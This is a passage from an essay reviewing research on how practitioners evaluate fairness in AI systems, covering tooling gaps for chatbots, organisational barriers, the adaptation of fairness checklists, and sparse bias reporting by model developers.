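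The same review reports that practitioners lack tools for conversational systems. They wanted to evaluate whole dialogues, including whether a chatbot keeps a consistent persona and matches its tone to the situation. Fairness libraries designed for classification mostly can't do this. The review also finds that generative AI has widened knowledge gaps, because practitioners struggle to say what a fair output is or whom it affects.

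Both findings can be true because they mostly concern different systems. A bank may use Fairlearn on its credit model every month and have nothing suitable for its customer-service chatbot. According to Deng and colleagues, most studies in the review cover predictive or traditional machine learning, and it is unclear whether their findings apply to generative AI. Rising use of the older toolkits is therefore weak evidence that they suit newer products.

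One study in the review also found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric a toolkit offered without knowing what the metrics meant, then used the results they liked to argue that the model was fair. Even if toolkit use has risen, it may still be low. The review summarises what interview and survey participants said rather than counting users, and the search of public code on GitHub found only 60 real-world projects.

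Dialogue needs its own evaluation tools because some failures can't be seen in a single answer. For example, a chatbot that handles leave requests might ask one employee for proof of illness in three successive messages but accept another employee's claim without proof. Each request may be polite and correct, so an evaluator can detect the unfairness only by comparing the whole conversations.

Newer interviews suggest that practitioners' own test data also often misses the context in which a system is used. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create, reuse or evaluate datasets for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. These practitioners' view of risk led them to overlook the setting, the kind of interaction and the particular user. Yet some risks arise over several turns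 of conversation, or when people from different cultures or speaking different languages use the system.

### Technical and organisational barriers

More than 120 of the 161 papers in Deng and colleagues' review mention a lack of expertise or training, more than 120 mention that companies give responsible-AI work too little priority, and more than 100 describe the available tools and guidelines as too abstract. These totals don't show which barriers are most serious, because they only count the papers that mention each one. It is more useful to ask which barriers a better tool could remove and which existed before generative models.

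| Barrier | Kind | Did teams with tabular models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say what a good answer is | Technical, and partly a matter of values | Less often, because they usually had labels |
| The training data may include the benchmark | Technical | Rarely, because they chose the training data |
| Any of several components may have caused a bad answer | Technical | Less often |
| Staff don't understand the metrics | Training | Yes |
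| Deadlines leave no time for fairness tests | Organisational | Yes |
| Nobody has clear authority to stop a release | Organisational | Yes |

Most of the organisational barriers are old, although fast-changing products make them worse. Teams often have to fit a fairness evaluation into a timetable that product developers have already set, so the test is superficial. Start-ups find it harder than large companies to make room for such work. A company can also split responsibility for it with suppliers so thoroughly that nobody has all the information.

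Practitioners persuade managers by pointing out that customers are asking for explanations, that an unfair product could damage the company's reputation, or that a law requires a test. Legal arguments work particularly well in companies that already have compliance departments. Deng and colleagues also warn that the result may be a committee and a stack of forms that satisfy a regulator without changing the product.

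Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. The review gives the share of papers with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but the United States is the most studied country by either figure. The studies also aren't independent of one another. Harvey did her interviews during an internship at Microsoft Research, five of the review's nine authors work there, and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft is an author of both papers. All of the review's authors had published studies that met its criteria for inclusion.

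*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) found similar organisational problems in a much wider sample, drawn from interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries. Fairness often came second to deadlines, missing features and model performance. About one person per country is too few to compare countries, but the range of countries makes it less likely that these priorities are peculiar to big American companies. The study covered AI in general, so it doesn't show whether generative products get less attention than others.

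Some companies now have staff for this work. The four practitioners in one part of *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) all worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. One, a compliance lead, handled safety tests before release and followed up on the findings through tickets and quarterly reports. Another judged how serious each reported failure was under the company's policy. Such roles at least make someone responsible for responding to a bad result, but we can't tell how common they are from four people at one platform.

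### Do checklists adapt more easily than metrics?

A checklist doesn't need a table of labels and predictions, so it might transfer to generative models better than a metric does. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied how 13 practitioners from seven organisations would adapt a general fairness checklist to their own work. Most of the researchers had helped to design the checklist, which covers a system from the first idea to monitoring after release.

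Many of its items still make sense for a team that builds on a rented language model.

| Checklist item | With a rented language model |
|---|---|
| List the system's uses and the people it may affect | Works for a product with one purpose, but the list may never end for a general chatbot |
| Define the data for development and testing, and look for possible harms | Works for the team's test data, but not for the model's training data |
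| Test with users from different groups and compare the results | Works, but comparing written answers may require a scorer |
| Check after launch that the system still meets its fairness criteria | Requires a metric, with all the problems of measuring generated text |

The checklist therefore carries over best where its items involve thinking about the product or talking to users. Items that require a measurement have the same problems as the metrics they rely on.

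Adapting even the easier items took work that participants' employers seldom recognised. A health team had to add rules about protecting patients' information. Others had to fit the checklist into existing privacy reviews or project software, turn each item into a task and assign it. One participant loved an item about who gains or loses power from a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it.

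Participants thought this work could be valuable in itself. One said that discussing the checklist at the start of a project prevented arguments later. When someone asked why a model included race or gender, the team could point to its earlier decision that it needed those columns to measure unequal effects. But participants often didn't know who should maintain the checklist, approve the answers or stop a project. One feared that if a compliance officer required it for every project, people would treat it as busywork.

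Only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist before, so much of the study records what people expected to do. The study didn't test whether adapting the checklist made any system fairer, or compare the checklist with a metric. Two participants worked on text prediction and machine translation, but neither had used a checklist. Madaio and colleagues only speculate about large language models, suggesting that teams may have to skip or reorder items because another company has already trained the model. They also leave open whether toolkits need the same kind of adaptation. The study supports the modest claim that people can adapt a checklist to their own product, which is much easier than adapting equalized odds to a reference letter. The same flexibility also lets a team complete an item with a vague answer.

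Studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe documentation as increasingly routine, and some practitioners' performance targets now include it. Yet only six of the 19 practitioners in the results-actionability study described documenting their evaluation methods for others. The difference may reflect whom the researchers interviewed, since companies with responsible-AI staff are more likely than small product teams to assign someone to document the work.

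In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They found that developers' reporting on bias was sparse and declining, even though model cards and system cards have become fairly standard. Outside evaluators covered bias more broadly and rigorously. An employer choosing a model can use their results, but only the developer can reliably say where the training data came from. In interviews, developers told the researchers that such disclosures got low priority unless they helped win customers or comply with a rule.
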